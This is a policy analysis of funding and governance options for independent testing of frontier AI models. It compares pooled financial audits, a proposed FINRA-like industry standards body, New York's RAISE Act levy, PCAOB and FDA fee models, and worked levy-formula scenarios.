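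The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which financial firms started in 2017, uses something close to a framework agreement. *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018) explains that members sign a general agreement, and those interested in a particular audit then sign a second one covering its scope and staffing. The cloud provider waives its confidentiality terms so the auditors can talk to each other. They plan the audit, inspect the provider's sites, check the facts with the provider and send it a final report. Each bank then decides for itself what the findings mean for its business.

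In the group's early audits, members paid their own costs and supplied their own auditors. BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*, a later event description, mentions a compensation structure that reflects the collective effort, which suggests that members found a way to repay those who did more of the work. These audits can be substantial; AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described one that ran from February to December 2024 and included on-site work in Europe and North America. Banks can also hire an outside auditor jointly. In Luxembourg, a lead bank represented several institutions in selecting the consultancy Wavestone to audit LuxTrust, a shared technology provider, according to *DORA* (2026), an article from ABBL, the country's banking association.

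Girg and Bahnemann illustrate the savings with two banks auditing the same provider, where each separate audit would take 100 units of the provider's effort. If 80 of those units are the same for both banks, a joint audit takes 120 units instead of 200. With ten banks, the same assumptions would give 280 units instead of 1,000. Five developers testing five different models would not get this saving, because each model needs its own examination. They could share the cost of designing tests and negotiating contracts, but most of the work would remain.

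The incentives are different too. A bank wants to find a cloud provider's weaknesses because an outage or data theft would hurt the bank, and its supervisor holds it responsible. A developer that commissions a test of its own model may want to find problems, but delays or bad publicity from the results would hurt it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a group of banks or hospitals auditing a developer whose models they all use. Even they would mostly care about risks to themselves, such as leaks and unreliable answers, and would have less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a virus.

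DORA does allow one arrangement that looks more like developers commissioning their own tests. For a pooled penetration test, in which specialists imitate real attackers, the supplier may hire the outside tester itself, but only if the test could reasonably be expected to harm the supplier's other customers or expose confidential data (preamble, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). One designated financial firm must direct the test (text reproduced by Springlex, 2022). A framework agreement for AI could similarly let the developer sign the contract while someone else directs the work.

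### What common terms would change

A common agreement would prevent a developer from choosing a tester because it would accept only three days of access or a veto over publication. Results would also be easier to compare, because the agreement could set the same computing budget for every model.

However, every developer would have to accept the terms, which gives the most reluctant one a lot of bargaining power. If the common clause copied OpenAI's right to approve reports, METR would be worse off than under its own arrangement, which gave the companies no such right over its risk report. The agreement should therefore set minimum terms and leave testers free to negotiate better ones.

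The developer would still pay for each test and decide when to order it. A rota would stop it from passing over a tester that had criticized it, but it could still order fewer tests or choose a narrower subject. Members could limit this by committing to a minimum set of tests for every major release. Testers would also still depend on the developer for access, though the contract would oblige it to provide access once it had ordered a test. A tester that got ten days of access instead of the promised four weeks might hesitate to bring a claim against a company that supplied a fifth of its income. It would be safer for the coordinator to publish the number of days promised and provided for every test, so that the tester did not have to complain.

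## An industry-funded standards body with its own testing

Under a shared contract, a coordinator can assign testers fairly, but the developer still orders and pays for each test. A permanent body could write and run the tests itself, with regular funding from the whole industry. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026. Ten weeks later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a version without the government supervision he had included.

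### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States could create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. He expected industry to provide most of the funding for the AI body. The sum would have to be large, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He gave no budget or formula for dividing the cost.

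The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. A company whose model reached the threshold would become a "Frontier Lab" and would share the model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. After release, the developer would work with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

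All of this would be voluntary at first. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US. The rule could cover foreign and open-weight models, but less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

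Developers would help design the early tests, which the body would revise perhaps every three months. It would later write its own secret tests, much as MLCommons hides some of its prompts. The essay proposes including independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board but does not specify how many. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including Turing Award winners, and the other seats held by industry, government and open-source developers.

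"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still comply. The essay gives no date or measurable condition for starting the mandatory stage and does not say whether the body would publish its results.

### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. Its authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which allows an association of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Federal law also requires most brokers that deal with the public to join such an association, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot simply leave.

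To register under the U.S. Code, the association must be able to enforce the law and its own rules, and must discipline members who break them, for example by fining, suspending or expelling them. It has to give accused members a fair procedure, keep fees reasonable and allocate them equitably, and avoid unnecessary burdens on competition. Members must have fair representation in choosing the directors, and at least one director must represent investors and the companies that issue securities.

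The SEC has final authority over FINRA's rules. FINRA must file rule changes, including new fees, with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), the SEC also examines FINRA's budget, governance and pay, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, audits how well the SEC oversees these areas.

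FINRA had operating revenue of \$1.66 billion in 2025. About 60% came from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's trading, income, staff and branches. Another 23% came from charges for services such as professional exams, and 17% from contract work, much of it for stock exchanges. Fines added only \$74.2 million, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, which also describes limits on what the money can pay for. These limits weaken any incentive to fine firms just to cover salaries.

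In the same year, FINRA returned \$150 million to its members in rebates, about twice what it imposed in fines. FINRA is a nonprofit that aims to break even, and unexpectedly heavy trading had raised its income. This could explain the rebates, which a critic might otherwise take as a sign that FINRA is eager to please the firms that pay it.

FINRA's enforcement record is mixed. In 2025 it conducted 970 routine examinations, fewer than one for every three member firms, and more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific concern. It barred 187 people from the industry and expelled one firm. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary cases that year, down 22% from 552 in 2024, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) describes a steady fall over the past decade. Yet total penalties,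 including money returned to customers, rose 77% to \$154 million, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported from the same analysis. Because the average penalty per case rose, the falling count is weak evidence that FINRA has become lenient.

Criticism from insiders is harder to dismiss. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) also recounts whistleblowers' complaints that FINRA did little about problem brokers at major firms. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages over their customers. After FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 firms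 that it thought deserved the label.

FINRA has two advantages that an AI body would lack. With 3,200 members, it can expel a firm without endangering its budget, whereas an AI body would depend on a handful of contributors. FINRA also hears from people who have lost money, and reviewed about 15,000 investor complaints in 2025. Few members of the public could tell that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, so an AI body would have to find most problems through its own tests.

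### What would need a statute

Developers could set up much of this structure by contract. They could not give it authority over companies that refuse to sign.

| Feature of FINRA | What developers could agree among themselves | What would need a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Members promise to pay for several years | Charging a developer that stays out |
| Examinations | Members open their models and records to inspectors | Inspecting a developer that refuses |
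| Penalties | Members accept fines and possible expulsion | Keeping an expelled developer out of the market |
| Board | Founders give outsiders most of the seats | Stopping the founders from changing this later |
| Public supervision | Officials attend meetings and comment on drafts | Giving an agency the power to reject or rewrite the rules |

The third row matters most because expulsion from FINRA can put a broker out of business, while a developer expelled from a private association could keep selling its models.

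Existing law would not cover an AI body. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. But the provision FINRA is registered under requires it to deny membership to anyone who is not a registered broker or dealer. An AI body could adopt FINRA's by-laws, but it could not register under the same provision unless Congress changed the law. Hassabis's mandatory stage would almost certainly need legislation too, although his essay does not mention Congress.

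The government has other ways to hold up a release. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Axios found no established rules or protocol behind the negotiations, and a standards body could supply those rules.

### From a White House draft to a private plan

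Hassabis's rivals welcomed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful, Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

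Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body that would have answered to the SEC. The most detailed public account of what followed, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays reporting by the news site The Information that officials had drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the plan. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump in person against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

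The three companies were already talking by 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

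SAFA would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the promises developers have made since 2023 into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. The working group discussed possible leaders including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes's involvement would lend SAFA credibility, but METR, which she heads, refuses money from developers, and SAFA would depend on it.

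As of 6 December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch. The White House had meanwhile moved ahead with a looser arrangement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a four-point accord on internal controls and independent audits. The accord kept the country on a self-regulatory course, as Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had opposed a common body, but both companies were willing to sign this accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

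Each signatory has until 31 December to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Unless SAFA starts within weeks, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it can decide who is qualified. It would then have to approve auditors already at work or tell its own founders to replace them.

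### Would it test models itself?

Hassabis wanted a body that ran tests. SAFA's organisers have not decided whether theirs would, and that decision will determine how much SAFA would change. If SAFA only certified auditors, it would exclude incompetent ones and perhaps those with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but "auditee pays" would continue. A developer could still choose the most lenient approved auditor, pay it directly and limit what it sees. If SAFA employed its own testers or assigned outside ones, a developer could no longer choose who tested its models.

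CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work. By May 2026 it had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web. The administration also replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

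Some members of SAFA's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complicated tests, and want to supplement its work with more testing. They haven't decided how the two bodies would divide the work or avoid duplicating it. An industry-funded body could offer higher salaries than the civil service, buy more computing power, and keep its staff through a change of administration. CAISI can more easily involve the intelligence agencies, and it does not rely on developers for its budget. CAISI could therefore keep the tests that require secret information, and SAFA could run the longer, more expensive tests that do not.

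The boundary would be hard to maintain, because an ordinary test can produce a dangerous result. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. They warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. The paper proposes a small group with security clearance that would use intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, without letting the government write them. Ratings would be public, developers would receive detailed findings in confidence, and the most sensitive details would be classified. The organisers would have to agree on these categories before the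 first test, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

### The case against self-policing

Critics of Hassabis's plan doubt that competing companies can restrain themselves. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner called self-regulation "not viable", and the analyst Carmi Levy described the proposal as a self-serving roadmap. Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg made similar criticisms of the industry in September. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

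Supporters reply that most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that only those companies can readily pay for testing on the necessary scale. FINRA similarly defends self-regulation by pointing to its members' expertise and saying that it costs taxpayers nothing. Hassabis would also balance industry money with independent directors, secret tests and federal supervision. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with credit ratings, because rating agencies could win business from one another by being generous, while a single body with compulsory membership would have no competitors.

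It is a much weaker defence of SAFA. Without a law, membership cannot be compulsory, and the current plan has no federal supervision. SAFA would have to rely mainly on an independent board, and Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. FINRA's public directors outnumber its industry directors, but critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

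They would separate the money instead. Funds from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, so that AI companies could not finance the rules they must obey. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations, with a body such as RAND covering national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology covering civil rights. Developers would also commit in a single agreement to several years of funding and access, including access to unreleased internal systems, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would protect the standards better than adding a few independent directors. But neutral money for standards would have to come from taxpayers or philanthropists, and the plan is less clear about who would pay the evaluators.

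Enforcement is another weakness. SAFA's organisers have not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepted that there were practical reasons for Hassabis's scheme to start as voluntary. But he wanted independent audits of whether companies were meeting the standards and a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory.

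The practical argument for a voluntary body is that it can begin work within months and improve its tests before anyone's right to sell a product depends on them. This matters when, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, there is no settled science of frontier testing and early results deserve only provisional confidence. Hassabis also expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige, which may persuade a developer to submit a model it expects to pass. But prestige gives a developer little reason to delay a model that has just failed, especially if a competitor is about to launch.

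The objection that companies would write their own rules is strongest where small wording choices decide who must do what. SAFA would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and so decide which companies it covers. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of testing, and some in the industry fear that the rules could shut out smaller competitors. The founders would also help decide how bad an incident must be before a company has to report it. Their technical knowledge is a good reason to consult them on both questions, but it does not require giving them a vote. One person involved with the Frontier Model Forum suggested that businesses and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to answer public concern.

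### An agency that can block releases

Amodei has called for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The agency would have the power to block unsafe models from the day it opens. Altman has proposed an international forum, led by the US, that would certify companies and countries and use access to models and markets to make them comply. All three executives want outside testing before release. Amodei and Hassabis disagree mainly about who should have the power to stop a release, and how soon.

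Suppose that ten days before a launch, testers find that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, and the developer thinks they have misread the results. During Hassabis's voluntary stage, the developer could release the model anyway. The body could object and, if its rules allowed, publish its findings. Under Amodei's system, the agency could hold the model back until the dispute was settled. This might prevent a disaster, but if the testers were wrong, it would delay a useful product because of an immature test.

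Opponents of an agency worry more about political control than about mistaken tests. The law professor Stavros Gadinis argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator controlled by the White House. Events in 2026 give him some support. The government froze one company's models without a rulebook, pressed another to limit a launch, and lost the head of its own testing centre within months. A private body with a secure income would be better protected from such pressure.

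But the same events also support Amodei, because the government improvised for lack of a proper system. A statute could specify what evidence an agency needs to block a model, how quickly it must decide and where a developer can appeal. An industry body offers no such protection against officials who use other powers, and SAFA would not have prevented the export-control order.

FINRA is a compromise between the two positions, since it handles daily supervision while the SEC keeps the legal authority. AI could have a similar division, with an industry-funded body running routine tests and an agency deciding whether a model may be released. Amodei may be open to such an arrangement, as his company is helping to plan SAFA although he prefers a regulator. The agency would still need enough testers of its own to check the body's work and to step in when the body's funders pressured it. CAISI could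 not yet do that for every major release.

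## A levy collected by a regulator

An agency that checks an industry body's tests, or runs its own, needs an income that the companies it examines cannot withdraw. Taxes can provide this, as they do for the UK AI Security Institute. The alternative is a levy that every developer above a certain size must pay to do business, with a public authority deciding how to spend the money.

The first argument for a levy is that developers should pay for the checks their frontier models make necessary, because they earn the revenue while much of the harm from a biological or computer attack would fall on people who never used the models. A levy is also compulsory, which solves the main problem with a voluntary fund, where developers can free-ride by staying out or stop paying when they dislike a finding.

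*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues think the most sensitive tests of advanced AI fit that description. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for auditing, and they recommend funding public institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees. But they studied how regimes matched their industries and did not measure how well each one worked, so their comparison makes a levy plausible but does not show that it would succeed.

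### New York's assessment

New York has already passed a levy on frontier developers, in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's similar law, SB 53, does not require developers to register or pay an assessment.

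The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Only a "large frontier developer" has to pay the levy. This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had gross revenue above \$500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company would meet the revenue threshold. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

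The state's Department of Financial Services will charge these developers "in pro rata shares". The Act doesn't define the shares, so the department will have to choose whether to make them equal or base them on revenue, the number of models or something else. The Act also doesn't set a rate or a maximum. The total depends on what the department spends.

That spending must go toward "administering the obligations imposed by this article". Large developers have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A new office in the department, DIGIT, will receive and review this material. The Act neither requires DIGIT to test models nor gives it a right to see them before release. A developer must describe how it uses outside testers, but it still picks and pays them.

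The assessment therefore funds an oversight office, not a testing programme. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* likewise describes the clause as funding "program administration". DIGIT could probably hire an expert to help it understand an incident report, because reviewing reports is one of its duties. Regular pre-release testing would be much harder to justify under the same wording, and a developer billed for it would have good grounds for a challenge.

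DIGIT is still small. In September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened registration on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The department's supervision of cryptocurrency firms gives some idea of how the office might grow. A 2022 state budget bill required those firms to help cover the department's costs (LegiScan, *NY A09008*), and CoinGeek later put the department's digital-asset unit at close to 50 employees. If DIGIT reached that size and each employee cost \$200,000 a year, it would need \$10 million a year, or \$2 million from each of five developers paying equally. The UK AI Security Institute, which does test models, has a budget several times larger.

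A developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share. The penalty for late payment is weaker. After a hearing, DIGIT can charge a late payer "an amount equal to the assessments owed", but it isn't clear whether this would be added to the original bill. The fine of \$1,000 a day applies to missing or false registration statements, not to unpaid assessments. For a company with billions in revenue, the only serious threat is the ban on operating, which the state would have to be willing to enforce.

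New York is funding testing separately. In January, Hochul announced a new state testing centre with \$30 million from the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and other donors (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). In November, her office announced that the centre would test frontier systems, carry out research and train safety specialists. The state will use compulsory payments to review developers' reports and a large private gift to test their models, which is almost the reverse of what supporters of a testing levy want.

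Under a further New York bill, developers would still choose their verifiers and pay them directly, outside the assessment. The State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May by Andrew Gounardes, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The bill includes useful protections. The developer could not make payment depend on the result or hire a firm in which it had a financial stake. From 2029 it would have to choose from state-accredited verifiers, and DIGIT would set their level of access. The verifier itself would publish a summary of its report.

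### Listed companies and the audit overseer

The accounting profession largely regulated itself until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards and punishes violations.

An annual "accounting support fee" supplies most of the board's budget, which was about \$400 million for 2025 and \$362 million for 2026. The board sets the budget, which the SEC must approve, and then divides most of the cost among listed companies in proportion to their market value, leaving out the smallest. Brokers and dealers pay a smaller part.

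Because thousands of companies share the cost, none can pressure the board by threatening its income. The fee goes to the board, which inspects auditors, and the auditors have no say in the amount. But the fee does not pay for the audits. A listed company still hires its own auditor, who therefore has a reason to keep the client happy. A levy modelled on the PCAOB's would give AI a well-funded inspector of testers, but developers would still pay for their own tests. New York would have something similar if it combined the RAISE assessment with the verifier bill.

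Companies cannot refuse to pay the PCAOB's fee, but the government can still shrink or close the board. The SEC cut the board's budget by 9% for 2026. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, although the provision did not survive in the Senate.

### Drug makers and review deadlines

The fees that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are closer to a charge for testing, because they fund the agency's review of particular products. By the early 1990s, the FDA often took about two years to decide whether to approve a new drug. Companies wanted faster decisions, and the agency wanted more reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the companies agreed to pay fees and the FDA committed to deadlines.

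A company now pays a fee for each application, about \$4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 for one that includes clinical data, and an annual fee for its approved products. It pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The annual fees are meant to supply about 80% of fee income, which keeps that income steady when companies submit few applications. The fees raise well over \$1 billion a year and cover about two thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drugs programme. The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six, though for most novel drugs it starts counting only after a 60-day filing period.

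The deadlines have attracted more criticism than the payments. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA's approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs it approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons, or to receive a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The estimates were very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and different co-authors, found a similar pattern. Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be riskier, which would explain part of the result. But a close deadline also gives reviewers an obvious reason to leave questions unanswered.

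Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014), in *Health Affairs*, estimated that 26.7% of drugs approved after the 1992 fee law received a black-box warning or left the market within 16 years, compared with 21.2% of drugs approved earlier. The types of drug and the methods for spotting side effects also changed over that period, so the fees may not have caused the difference.

Faster approval also saves lives when the drug works. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew was 56,000 years. On those figures faster approval was worthwhile, although the estimate of the loss excludes injuries from drugs that stayed on sale.

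A levy for AI testing could copy the FDA's fees without its deadlines. Developers will want something in return for their money, most naturally a guaranteed decision date. Hassabis's proposal already has a review period of up to 30 days. If testers found something alarming on day 28, a fixed limit would push them to decide before they understood it. A better rule would let testers extend the review if they identified a specific unresolved danger, and would require them to publish how often they did so.

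### Online platforms and the European Commission

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the European Commission the main supervisor of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 43, the companies reimburse the Commission for the cost of supervising them. The Commission estimates what it will spend in the coming year and divides the bill mainly according to each service's average number of monthly users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. The first round of fees came to about €45 million.

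The limit on each company's share protects unprofitable businesses, but it also means that a platform that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has and however much supervision it needs. Its more profitable rivals make up the difference, and Meta complained about this. The same limit would suit AI poorly, because a developer that spent everything it earned on computing power would have no net income and could owe nothing while training the most capable model in the world.

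Meta and TikTok challenged the first fees in court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting each company's fee, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions. The method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fees in place for up to 12 months to give the Commission time to redo them.

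The companies won because a number that determined their bills had not gone through the correct procedure, but they did not win the right to free supervision. New York's undefined "pro rata shares" could face a similar problem under American law. DIGIT has the power to make rules, and publishing a formula for comment before sending the first bills would be safer than explaining one afterwards.

### Dividing \$100 million among three developers

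Three hypothetical companies illustrate how much the levy formula affects what each company pays. Company A is a technology giant that trains frontier models but has much larger businesses in advertising and cloud computing. Company B makes only AI and rents most of its computing power. Company C is a newcomer with a single frontier model.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
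| Total revenue | \$350 billion | \$48 billion | \$2 billion |
| Revenue from AI | \$50 billion | \$48 billion | \$2 billion |
| Capital spending | \$180 billion | \$15 billion | \$5 billion |
| Training compute in the year (operations) | 5 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Frontier models released in the year | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a regulator needs \$100 million a year for testing. It adds up the chosen quantity for all three companies, then charges each company a share of the \$100 million equal to its share of that total.

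| Contribution base | A pays | B pays | C pays | C's payment as a share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | \$87.5 million | \$12 million | \$0.5 million | 0.025% |
| Revenue from AI | \$50 million | \$48 million | \$2 million | 0.1% |
| Capital spending | \$90 million | \$7.5 million | \$2.5 million | 0.125% |
| Training compute | \$50 million | \$40 million | \$10 million | 0.5% |
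| Fee per model | \$40 million | \$50 million | \$10 million | 0.5% |
| Equal shares | \$33.3 million | \$33.3 million | \$33.3 million | 1.7% |

Total revenue is the easiest base to check, because companies already report it and accountants already audit it, but a levy on it would also charge Company A for selling advertisements. Counting only revenue from AI would be fairer and would cut A's bill by \$37.5 million, but someone would have to decide how much of a search engine's income comes from the model behind it. A would have a strong incentive to argue for a low figure, which B would have reason to dispute because it would pay most of the difference.

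Basing a levy on capital spending favours companies that rent their computing power, as it would in the proposed AI Assessment Fund. Company B pays a twelfth of what Company A pays, although it does almost as much training.

Of these measures, training compute is the most closely related to a model's need for testing, but the link is loose because a company that finds a more efficient way to train would pay a smaller levy for an equally dangerous model. Developers also tend to keep the figure secret, so the regulator would need access to their records. The RAISE Act already uses compute to decide which models it covers, so DIGIT may have to check it anyway, but checking whether a company is above a threshold is easier than measuring how far above it is.

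A fee per model matches the testers' workload most closely, but it also gives developers a reason to release fewer models or to call a new model an update. The income also varies from year to year. If Company B skipped two releases, a fixed fee of \$10 million per model would bring in \$20 million less that year, while the testers' salaries stayed the same.

Combining annual and per-product fees, as the FDA does, deals with some of these problems. If the regulator raised 80% of the \$100 million from AI revenue and 20% from a fee per model, A would pay \$48 million, B \$48.4 million and C \$3.6 million. Most of the income would be predictable, a company with many releases would pay more than one with few, and the fee for an extra model would be too small to affect whether a company launched it. This combination looks like the best starting point, provided the regulator first publishes its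 definition of AI revenue.

Equal shares and a formula based on total revenue would both fit the words "pro rata", but the choice matters even for a small levy. If these three were the only payers in New York and DIGIT cost \$10 million, the newcomer would owe \$3.3 million under equal shares and \$50,000 under the revenue formula.

### Washington, Brussels and London

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would create a new regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent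 verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a model is released.

Hashim and colleagues mention no fee on developers in the SAFE AI, MONITOR or FRONTIER Acts. Their comparison focuses on the regulator's powers, so it does not rule out a funding clause. How urgently each Act needs such a clause depends on who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators, and without a levy Congress would have to fund their salaries every year. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verifiers, who would probably bill the developer unless the law provided another payer. Congress could then end up requiring outside testing across the industry while making it normal for developers to pay their own testers.

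An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such size categories could also determine who pays a levy. There would be time to write the levy formula, because most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately.

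The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not impose an equivalent of the platform fee on companies that make general-purpose models. The AI Office, which supervises these companies, is part of the European Commission and relies on the EU budget. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the EU has not made developers pay for this testing. New York makes developers pay but has no legal power to test their models.

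Britain has no levy on frontier developers, but it has a precedent for one. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, large online services pay fees to cover the cost of their regulator, Ofcom. Parliament could fund the AI Security Institute the same way, though it would first have to give the institute some legal standing as a regulator, or explain why companies should pay for tests they can still decline.

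### Dependence on the companies that pay

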